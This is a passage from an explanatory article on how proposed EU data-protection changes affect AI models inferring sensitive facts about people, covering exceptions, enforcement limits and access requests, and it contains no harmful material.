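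The Council accepted an exception for sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems, with added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). None of the changes the article describes would alter which data count as sensitive, so the Lithuanian ruling would apparently stand. But a sensitive inference can still be lawful if it falls under an exception. The final wording will determine whether this exception would let a company deliberately infer people's sexual orientation, or only protect it from liability for sensitive facts that turn up in training data.

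The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that a separate provision, on ordinary personal data, would presume a legitimate interest whenever a company uses such data in the context of AI, including decades-old chats and social media posts by people who were never its customers. The Council added references to safeguards such as the right to object, but noyb replies that these would apply anyway. White describes the provision more mildly, as clarifying the legal basis for using personal data in AI training.

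If noyb is right, a company could more easily justify running a model over an old forum archive to infer where people live and what they earn. It would still need a separate exception to infer facts covered by the Lithuanian ruling, such as their health or religion.

### What enforcement can reach

Authorities can act most easily against companies that have offices, money and customers. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles on the German news site netzpolitik.org, includes a 2026 report that a Microsoft subsidiary must pay a record fine over sensitive data from the gay dating app Grindr. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The risk of such a fine could deter an advertiser or insurer from building profiles that would earn it little by comparison.

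An inference is harder to detect than a leaked record because it can happen entirely inside one company. An applicant who pays more for insurance may never learn that a model guessed they had an illness. The GDPR lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, which can include what it has inferred. A November 2026 article in *Digitaler Omnibus* describes Uber drivers using such requests to defend their rights as workers. It also cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the omnibus would weaken employees' data protection rights. The Council wants to make it easier for organisations to handle "unfounded or excessive" requests. If companies can reject more requests on those grounds, it will be harder for people to find out what a model has inferred about them.

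Data protection law does little against a stalker with an open-weight model. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, so it may not apply to someone who privately profiles a former partner. Even where it applies, an authority would first have to find out about an inference made on a home computer. Police can act on what the stalker does next, such as following the commuter home, but by then the stalker already has the information.
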